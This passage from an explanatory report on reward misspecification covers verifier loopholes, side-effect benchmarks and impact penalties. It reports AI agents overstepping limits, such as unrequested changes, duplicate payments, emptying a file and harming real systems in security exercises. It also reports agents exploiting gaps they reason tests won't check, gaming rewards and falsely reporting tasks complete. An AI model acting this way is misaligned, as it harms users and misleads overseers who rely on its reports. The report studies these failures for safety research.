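People can also supply the missing information directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that must pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so it is unclear from the preferences whether size or colour matters. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", training can make the score difference depend on the part of the robot's representation that matches this reason. In tests under changed conditions, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods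 it was compared with.

A single human choice can be enough when the alternative rewards are already known. Armstrong and colleagues' system used CoinRun levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, to produce two candidate rewards. A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that maximised the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

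Collecting more comparisons may not help if they aren't chosen to resolve a particular ambiguity. In a preliminary trial, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took 10 runs from the latest policy, labelled comparisons that included them, and retrained the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the robot still performed badly.

Developers can easily separate features once they have listed them. Suppose they list 20 objects, including the vase, and toss a coin for each object in each room to decide whether to put it on the route. The chance that a particular other object appears in exactly the same rooms as the vase is 1 in 2 for one room and 1 in 1,024 for ten. But if the person who sets up the rooms always puts a white mat under the vase and nobody lists the mat, even ten thousand rooms will not separate the mat from the vase.

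Such patterns are easy to miss in large data sets. Murray and colleagues found that the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85% of them in a single set of coding problems. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for. Each data set had a sensible purpose, and the link between formal language and code appeared only when the developers combined them. Methods that search for unknown gaps try to find such patterns without being given a list of them.

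Sometimes developers know which two explanations they need to separate but cannot score the cases that would separate them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI trained to answer questions about the weather, including facts that its developers cannot observe. It could learn to report what it believes, or to give answers that the evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators are right throughout training, both policies earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct. Only a question that the evaluators get wrong would separate the two policies, and on that question their feedback would reward the wrong answer.

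## What a trained network stops representing

Most of the fixes discussed so far work only if the robot can still tell an intact vase from a broken one. An encoder trained only on the delivery reward may have lost that distinction.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Many agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the reward and the next situation after each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model only has to be right about what affects its use. Planning repeatedly computes

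r + γ v(s′)

where r and s′ are now the model's predictions, v is a function that gives each situation a value, and γ weights later rewards as before. The planner averages this over the actions its policy may take and the situations that may follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose γ is 1 and the robot is about to take the second step of the short route, which breaks the vase. Three steps will then remain, so the next situation is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the step is worth −1 + 7 = 6. A model that wrongly predicts an intact vase also gives 6, because the delivery is worth the same either way. The model can therefore use the same internal state for "intact" and "broken" when calculating this value.

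Adding functions can make the test stricter. With a function that equals 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken, the correct model gives −1 and the wrong model gives 0. A function equal to twice the delivery value would not expose the mistake, because both models would give 13. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the set of policies and functions grows, the set of acceptable models shrinks to just the true one.

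An agent with a single task doesn't need a model that passes every such test. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) tests a model only with functions that give some policy's actual return. A model can then be right about every policy's return, and planning with it can produce an optimal policy, even if it makes arbitrary predictions about features that never affect the return. The paper's example is the background of an image. A vase that the reward omits is another.

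They also show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero, a well-known planning algorithm, minimises an upper bound on a model's error by this standard. The drawback appears when the model is used for a new purpose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluated unseen policies poorly, which limited how much further planning could improve the agent.

### Training that drops distractors

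Value equivalence allows a network to stop representing the vase but doesn't force it to. Limited capacity pushes it to do so, and designers often add to that pressure because irrelevant detail can use capacity that the task needs. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) tested DreamerV3, an agent whose world model learns by reconstructing camera images. The agent had to make a simulated cheetah run against a background of coloured squares. The pattern of squares was intricate but entirely predictable from the time and the agent's last action. The world model learned to reconstruct the squares accurately, but not the cheetah.

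Their remedy weights each object in the image by how strongly the policy's action depends on its pixels. It spreads a tenth of the total weight evenly over the image, because training can otherwise get stuck with a bad policy and a bad model. If the policy ignored the vase, the vase would get little more than its share of that tenth. The model would then learn little about vases, which would make it harder for the policy to start using them.

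Bisimulation is a stricter rule for merging states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Two states that differ only in whether a vase is broken are bisimilar if that difference never affects the reward. If the shards would jam the robot's wheels during tomorrow's delivery, the states stay separate even though today's rewards are equal.

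Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trained an encoder whose code has to predict the reward and the next code, but not the image. They tested it on six control tasks with videos playing behind the robot, a moving camera and body colours that changed. Its average return was 701, compared with 277 for DreamerV3 and 417 for a version of their own network that had to reconstruct the image. The reconstructing version did better on one task, in which a robot has to walk.

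The codes show what the network dropped. Freed and colleagues placed one of 88 indoor scenes behind a robot arm lifting a cube, then found the five most similar codes for each image. With DreamerV3, 40.9% of these came from images with the same background, compared with 8.0% for the new method. If the codes held no information about the background, the figure would be about 1.1%.

This improves performance on the task, but the method identifies distractors only by their lack of effect on reward, so it would ignore an unscored vase just as it ignores the videos. It keeps things that the agent cannot influence if the reward depends on them. In one task, the arm has to reach a target that its actions do not move, and the method scored 930, compared with 332 for DreamerV3. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that details discarded for one task may be essential for another, so the network has to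 relearn its codes when the reward changes.

The learning algorithm also affects which states a network represents as similar. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained nearly identical networks to solve the same maze. DQN, which learns the value of each action, produced similar codes for places that play the same role in the maze. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, produced similar codes for places with the same best action. A network trained with PPO might therefore fail to clearly distinguish places that differ in reward, such as two where the best action is to go straight but one is worth 7 points and the other 2.

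### What a capable agent must encode

An agent that can pursue many goals has less freedom to forget. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's policy contains a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
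- The agent observes the full state and has at least two actions.
- It can pursue any goal built from up to n sub-goals in sequence, including a choice between two such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

The proof presents the agent with either-or goals. Suppose one option requires an action to have a certain result at most 10 times in 50 tries, and the other requires more than 10. A competent agent's choice then gives information about how likely that result is. Varying the threshold narrows the estimate, and nobody needs to look inside the network. If the true probability of a result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

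√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer sequences. But suppose that passing a shelf knocks a vase to the floor 1% of the time, the agent handles 51 sub-goals, and its failure rate is 0.5. The bound is then

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (50 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.028

This bound is larger than the event's own probability, so a model that puts the chance at zero satisfies it, being off by only 0.01. For an event with a probability of 50%, the bound is 0.14, which rules out an estimate of zero. With the same failure rate, the agent would have to handle about 400 sub-goals before the bound for the 1% event fell below 0.01. Rare events can do the most damage, but Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn every rare transition. An agent may still know more than the theorem guarantees.

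A second theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met by their next action. Such an agent's policy may contain no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. If one action is always the best choice, the agent picks that action whether it succeeds 60% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers could still recover a model from these agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

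The delivery robot has only one goal, so the theorem does not imply that it encodes anything about vases. A household robot that could reliably keep a vase intact or break it on request would have to encode how vases break. It could still break one while delivering a box, because the theorem does not cover how the agent uses that information.

### Penalising a merged state

Suppose a vase stands on the short route in 10% of rooms, and the robot's encoder gives the same code to rooms with and without it. The designer now subtracts 10 points for breakage. Training can assign only one value to the short route, 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4. This still exceeds the long route's 2 points, so the robot always takes the short route and breaks every vase on it.

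A penalty of 40 would lower the value of the short route to 1, so the robot would take the long route everywhere and waste three steps in the 90% of rooms that have no vase. A robot that could tell the rooms apart would avoid every vase and earn an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. No penalty can achieve this result while the codes are the same.

If the encoder is still training, the new penalty can train it to represent the difference. If the developers have frozen it, they must first retrain it on the original camera images, because a log that stores only the codes no longer contains the difference. An impact penalty computed from the same codes would also miss the vase.

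Keeping more information from the start would avoid this. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove that a code trained to preserve as much as possible about what follows each action is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state, provided the data reach all states. If the training leaves out the action, the code can merge states that need different actions. In an example with four states, that mistake cut the return from 1.0 to 0.5. But the fuller code also retains everything predictable, including distractions like the coloured squares that crowded out the cheetah.

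### What language models keep

Large language models start out representing much more of the world, because they learn to predict ordinary text before any task training. That text mentions vases, privacy, and many other things that no task reward covers. Later training may or may not remove this information.

Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning removes little of what a network already represents. *RL's Razor* (2025) took models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task and compared their internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as the original model's representations, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement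 learning preserved most of the original model's internal features, while supervised fine-tuning erased some and added many new ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports the same contrast.

These are broad averages, and a model could lose one important distinction without changing them much. A more specific test uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions and probed a billion-parameter model at 13 points during reward training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of mistake scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, with no clear trend. But arithmetic mistakes affect the reward, so training put little pressure on the model to stop representing them.

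In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how six models distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, a distinction further from most training tasks. At the positions where the models read the text, probes trained on their original versions worked almost as well on the final versions, but the models' own answers became less accurate on average. In most cases where Laubrock could compare training stages, the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, and the later preference and reinforcement stages added little to it.

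Probes for whether a negated statement is true were also perfect or nearly so in every model, including several original models that had answered wrongly. Post-training improved those answers. A model's answers are therefore a poor guide to what it encodes, just as an agent may state a risk and then proceed. The authorship result is weaker evidence of retention than it looks, because simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did. Any network that reads the words would be unlikely to lose that information.

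*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured how clearly models separate concepts relevant to alignment, which are closer to the kind of information that a task reward omits. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the separation for some concepts, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers tended to preserve it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because the features that weakened were more associated with the content of the problem, while those that grew stronger were mainly associated with formatting and the structure of reasoning. These changes were small, however, and mostly in the late layers.

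Longer training might do more damage. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. If French returned to the training data before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much harder afterwards.

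In experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues traced the slow loss to random noise that accumulates in the network's weights. When they cut the learning rate, the size of each update, to a tenth, the change in behaviour took about 10 times as many steps and the loss of the representation took about 100 times as many. Information can therefore fade even when training does not act to remove it. Penalizing changes to the weights from their original values delayed or prevented the loss of the representation without slowing the change in behaviour. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the timing may differ under reinforcement learning.

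## Language-model agents graded only on the requested task

A language model can represent many effects of its actions even when its reward depends on only one of them. Agents that send messages, edit records or write code often learn partly from a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent did the task. If the verifier checks only the requested change, the agent's other changes do not affect the score.

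### From verdict to reward

During training, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the verifier gives each run 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe how GRPO, a common training method, compares the runs in such a group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

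Training makes a run's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent has to send three payment requests. In a group of four runs, two send each request once, one also repeats the last request, and one sends nothing. A verifier that checks only whether the three requests were sent gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantage is +0.58 for each passing run and −1.73 for the run that sent nothing, so training encourages the run with the duplicate as much as the correct ones. If the verifier also rejected the duplicate, that run's advantage would be −1 and the correct runs' would be +1. If all four runs passed, every advantage would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

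In software engineering, a postcondition requires that the requested change be present at the end, and a frame condition requires that nothing else has changed.

Verifiers make other mistakes too. In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one experiment, a verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model had a strong incentive to use the keyword because it raised the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to 1. A duplicate payment request doesn't raise the reward, since the run would have earned 1 without it.

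### An audit of two verifiers

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks' verifiers enforce both conditions. In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated everyday apps through code. In WorkArena, it uses a web browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Researchers also use tasks from both benchmarks to train agents.

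The audit adapted mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich edited by hand runs that had done the task correctly. Some edits left out work or changed a requested value, and others added an unrequested change. Each edited run used the benchmark's normal actions. The audit counted a pass as wrong only if independent evidence, such as a separate reading of the stored data, showed the planted error.

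| Planted error | AppWorld: runs graded / wrongly passed | WorkArena: runs graded / wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 / 0 | 93 / 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 / 6 | 36 / 36 |

(The WorkArena verifier did pass nine runs that left out a field, but in each case the form's default was already the requested value, so the saved record was correct.)

In AppWorld, the unrequested change was always a repeat of the run's last change to stored data. The 48 tasks came from 16 templates, with three variants of each. For 11 templates, the repeat changed nothing further, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. For the other five, the repeat changed the data again. The tests caught this in three of the five templates and missed it in all six tasks from the other two.

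In one of the two templates, some coworkers still owe money for a work dinner, and the agent has to request each person's share through Venmo, a payment app. The correct run sends three requests. The edited run repeats the last one, so one coworker receives the same request twice. The tests check which tables changed, whether older requests are intact, and whether each receiver's new request has the right amount. But they match requests by receiver, so they miss the duplicate. If Ana owes $20 and gets two requests for $20, both end up as the single entry "Ana: 20", the same as if she had received one.

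The other template asks the agent to add songs to a queue. Its tests compare sets of songs, which count a repeated song only once.

The repair added one assertion to each template. The first requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. With these assertions, the tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, so the repaired tests catch duplicates but do not enforce the whole frame condition.

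WorkArena's form verifier is designed to fail a run if the agent changes a field outside the task. A script in the web page sets a flag when this happens, and the verifier checks the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the verifier ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich had planned 84 comparisons, but 48 could not be completed or failed a validity check, so the result covers 12 fields on two types of form.

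The software that runs WorkArena checks after every step, and a step may contain one action or several. Abrich therefore repeated the test on the same 12 fields with a check after each field entry. The verifier caught the extra field in every run that filled it first. When the run filled it last, the verifier caught all four drop-down menus but gave full reward for all eight text and reference fields. According to Abrich, a browser reports a new menu choice immediately but reports new text only when the cursor leaves the field. If the run fills that field last, the cursor leaves it at the click on "submit", just before the page and its flag disappear. A repaired copy that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

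Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between the two rows of the table partly reflects where Abrich searched most. The counts show that these loopholes exist, but not how common such loopholes are or how often agents end up using them.

### What training does with a duplicate

Three published training methods reportedly use 90 AppWorld tasks. The benchmark's released training set is the same size and includes the three dinner tasks. One method gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, another gives the fraction of tests passed, and the third adds credit for progress. All three rewards depend only on the test results, so the duplicate gets the same reward as the correct run. Abrich concludes that training on such a reward would neither push an agent towards the duplicate nor correct an agent that already produces it. An audit for exploits that raise the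 score would also miss the duplicate.

The result can then depend on the agent's existing habits, because both kinds of passing run earn the same reward but the update favours whichever is already more common. In the simple REINFORCE model from earlier, with one adjustable score for each kind of run, an agent could start with 20% correct runs, 40% runs with a duplicate and 40% failures. After five updates with a step size of 1, the verifier's pass rate would rise from 60% to 87%. Correct runs would rise only from 20% to 22%, while runs with a duplicate would rise from 40% to 64%. If the first two starting percentages were swapped, correct runs would gain most of the probability instead.

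A reward can also favour duplicates if repeating an action makes the task more likely to succeed. Suppose each request silently fails to arrive 10% of the time. An agent that sends it once passes in 90% of runs, and an agent that always sends it twice passes in 99%. A verifier that ignores duplicates therefore rewards sending twice. An agent that checks whether the request arrived, and resends it once if it didn't, would also pass in 99% of runs, so the reward doesn't favour checking over repeating blindly. The same kind of pressure leads an optimizer to sacrifice an attribute that its objective omits.

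Agents sometimes repeat the payment call in unedited runs. Among AppWorld's released baseline runs from 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of these made the same call twice. In six of the 29, the database ended up with two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed, nine partly because a test required exactly one new request. These runs came from test tasks outside the two affected templates, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not that it has ever earned an undeserved reward.

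### How often agents change something extra

A benchmark that measures extra changes has to specify what the agent may change as well as what it should achieve. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a goal and a list of authorized changes, and a program compares the agent's successful changes with both. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the system contains an internal ticket about the same outage. Replying meets the goal, but also commenting on the ticket is a violation, even if the comment is accurate.

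Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

More than half of all violations in the benchmark come from ambiguous requests. In 45 tasks, the user's words fit more than one item, such as two emails from Alice with the same subject. The agent was told to ask a question in such cases, so any change before asking counts as a violation. The models made such a change in 38.8% of these runs. These tasks also inflate the 12.8% figure, because they have no goal conditions and so count as having met their goal. Without them, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change.

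That 4.1% is the better estimate of how often these models did what the user clearly asked and then did something more. It measures departures from a permission list, not harm, and a user might welcome some of the extra changes. The models are also several months older than the current ones.

Success rates were a poor predictor of how often agents made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

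*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for coding agents. On its 150 tasks, frontier agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did the requested work 95% of the time on average, but completed only 37% of the tasks without causing the specific harm that each task's second test checks for. One task asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same content twice if it is run again. An agent met this last requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change.

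Chen and colleagues searched for tasks that cause harm, so the 37% does not estimate how safe these agents are in ordinary use. One model made small changes to an existing task and wrote a test for a possible harm, and a second model then attempted the task. If the second model did the work and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the task as a candidate. If not, the first model revised the wording, for up to five attempts. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the benchmark consists of the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

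Suppose an agent does harm 60% of the time on 20 of every 1,000 ordinary requests and never on the other 980. Its overall rate of harm is then 1.2%, but its rate on a benchmark made up of only the 20 risky requests would be 60%.

VeriHarm-Bench establishes that the harms carry over between models. The agents in the final test had no part in choosing the tasks and were stronger than the models that did, but they still did the requested work and caused the harm in 58% of runs. A verifier that used only the task test would have missed the harm and rewarded nearly all of these runs.

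### Causes other than grading

These benchmarks record only the behaviour of trained agents. An agent that comments on an extra ticket may have learned this from human examples, from ratings that favour eager help, or from training with a verifier that did not score the comment. Benchmark results cannot show which, because the models compared differ in many aspects of training at once.

Some extra changes have a cause outside the model. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied what agents do when a request times out and they cannot tell whether it took effect. The tests used simulated services for billing, email, posts and similar work. Nearly all the instructions specified that each action should happen exactly once.

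When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, frontier models checked first and produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. In 56% of runs where the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the model sent the request again, and both requests eventually took effect. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs.

Better judgement cannot fully solve the second case. Li compares a situation where the original request is lost with one where it is only delayed, which look identical to the agent. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must resend it at some point. If the original is only delayed but arrives after that point, the result is a duplicate. The agent could avoid this by stopping to ask a person, but then it would not finish the job by itself.

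Changing the services worked much better. An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When every write accepted such a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models. Training alone could not have produced this improvement, even with a verifier that penalised every duplicate. But grading still matters, because agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something. A reward based on such reports would have counted those runs as successes.

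### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for a cause in training after four incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions against real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have involved only simulated ones. Its 2026 assessment describes two problems, recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify continuing). In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

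The company did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found milder forms in training runs, where a model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. The most common form, found in 42% of the flagged runs for Mythos 5, was reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. In one example, the model reasoned that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules, but that grading depended only on the final state of a file.

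This is direct evidence that a model can detect a gap in its verifier and use it as an excuse. But the behaviour did not become more common during training. For Mythos 5, the share of flagged runs was 3.4% early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. For Claude Opus 5, it stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. Anthropic infers that its training does not directly encourage biased reasoning.

A reward that ignores the behaviour should also produce a flat rate. The rate should have risen if breaking the constraint raised the reward, and fallen if the verifier had penalised it consistently. The figures therefore suggest that training did not teach the models to reason this way, but they are consistent with training leaving the habit uncorrected. They are weak evidence about the incidents themselves, because Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild forms are related to the severe one.

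In something closer to an experiment, Anthropic also took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained one copy with a larger set of alignment environments, which are tasks designed to reward the model for staying within appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this and does not try to get around the obstacle. Simulated tests rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The midway version averaged about 5.2, the copy trained with the added environments averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

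Changing what the reward covers can therefore change how a model reasons about constraints. But the added environments were varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking for unrequested changes. It also does not show what originally caused the problem, since changing the reward can correct a habit that the original reward did not cause.

### Training with and without the check

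The closest available test comes from code repair. A model that fixes a bug can also rewrite working code around it, and correctness tests usually don't detect the extra changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of a bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

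Zhu and colleagues made such tasks by planting small faults in working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with different rewards. A failed repair earned −0.2. Under the full reward, a repair that passed earned

0.1 − excess edit

where the excess edit is how much more of the code the model changed than the smallest repair required, as a share of the code's length. A minimal repair therefore earns 0.1. A working repair with an excess of 0.4 earns −0.3, which is worse than failing.

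The table shows results on kinds of faults that did not appear in training. Added complexity is a standard score for features such as extra branches and nesting.

| Reward | Repairs that passed | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding the edit term cut the excess by almost three-quarters, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. This is good evidence that a model trained only on the requested result makes more unneeded changes than the same model also trained to limit them. But the comparison is between two trained models, so it isn't evidence that the narrow reward created the tendency. Training on correctness alone may have left the original model's habits in place.

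When Zhu and colleagues asked frontier models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that the models over-edit partly by default rather than from a lack of ability.

Extra code is also a milder side effect than an extra payment. Of 530 working repairs with very large edits, about a third changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data. Many of the rest only made the code longer and harder to review.

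Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo3 7B, with a related reward and found a cost. Their reward multiplies a test score by a similarity score:

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size / developer's edit size)

Edit size here combines the number of characters and the number of lines changed. The trained model's edits were less than half as large as the untrained model's on most of the code it was given, and more of them passed all the tests, except on code that Olmo3 7B had written itself. But the trained model returned the code unchanged in about 20% of tasks, and it sometimes skipped small changes the task needed, such as replacing an old name everywhere it appeared.

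The formula helps explain this. The test score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. If the unchanged code still builds and passes the old tests, doing nothing gets 0.6 with a similarity of almost 1. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's gets 0.75. A perfect edit three times that size gets only 0.5, less than the model would get by leaving the code alone. Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one and with a strict prompt, but not with a model trained on tests alone, so their experiment does not separate the effect of the similarity score from that of further training.

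Developers can also reward restraint in specific situations. OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

Training an agent to confirm irreversible actions may not carry over to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on example runs that asked for confirmation before any irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting an event. One model's task success rose from 53% to 99% with the office tools used in training, and from 74% to 83% with shopping tools it had never seen. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to new tools. By default, the models saw each tool's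 name and description but no label marking it as irreversible, so they learned to connect confirmation with particular names. Showing them the labels helped only a little. In the training tools, each name always went with the same effect.

There is more evidence on verifiers that pass work the agent has not done. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), agents trained on a task collection that still contained flawed verifiers learned shortcuts and scored lower on average than the paper's main model. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage cheating on tests. In a simplified simulation of an earlier incident, this variant attacked an outside party in 38% of runs, and the eight ordinary models tested never did. Flawed verifiers do not always have such an effect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete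 tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

In these experiments, the reward favors cheating, so a model has a reason to learn it. The experiments don't show what happens when an agent completes the task but also makes an extra change that the reward ignores. Abrich trained no agent and knows of no comparable study of side-effect loopholes. To fill this gap, the audit proposes training one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired tests, with the same computing power, and counting duplicates throughout training. If duplicates became more common only under the original tests, narrow grading would be a cause. If they stayed level under the original tests and declined under the repaired ones, narrow grading would only be failing to correct a habit the agent already had.

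## Penalising side effects without listing them

The repaired AppWorld tests catch duplicates but not unrequested music, because such tests catch only the changes somebody thought to list. An impact penalty needs no list. It lowers the agent's reward for any change, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for the changes the task needs.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs. A robot delivering a box can avoid the vase by taking a longer route, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. A penalty of the right size would outweigh the small gain from the short route but not the large reward for the omelette.

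### A baseline and a measure of change

The penalised reward for a step is

r − β · d(s; b)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the step, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately. There are three common baselines:

- **Starting state:** the room as it was when the robot began.
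- **Inaction:** the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing in place of its latest action.

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. A discounted version uses γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1, so R is smaller when the route is longer. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline state. Any irreversible action raises this measure to its maximum of 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

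Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has lost access to:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. A state adds to the penalty only if the agent could reach it more easily from the baseline than from its current state.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the penalty for taking action a in state s as

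(λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary goals, ∅ means doing nothing, λ is the weight, and Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on goal i after that action. Because of the absolute-value bars, gains in ability are penalised as well as losses. Nobody needs to want the auxiliary goals. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also leave intact what people need to pursue their own.

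### The weight that saves the vase

Suppose the delivery robot can stand in 20 places and the vase is either intact or broken, which gives 40 states. (The box makes no difference here, because the robot can always carry it back.) Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer reach the 20 states in which it is intact, so relative reachability is 20/40 = 0.5. With the stepwise baseline, the robot pays for this once:

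- Short route: 5 − 0.5β
- Long route: 2

The long route scores higher if β is above 6. With either of the other baselines, the penalty applies at every step while the vase is broken. The robot breaks the vase on the second of five steps, so the penalty applies four times, and the long route scores higher for any β above 1.5.

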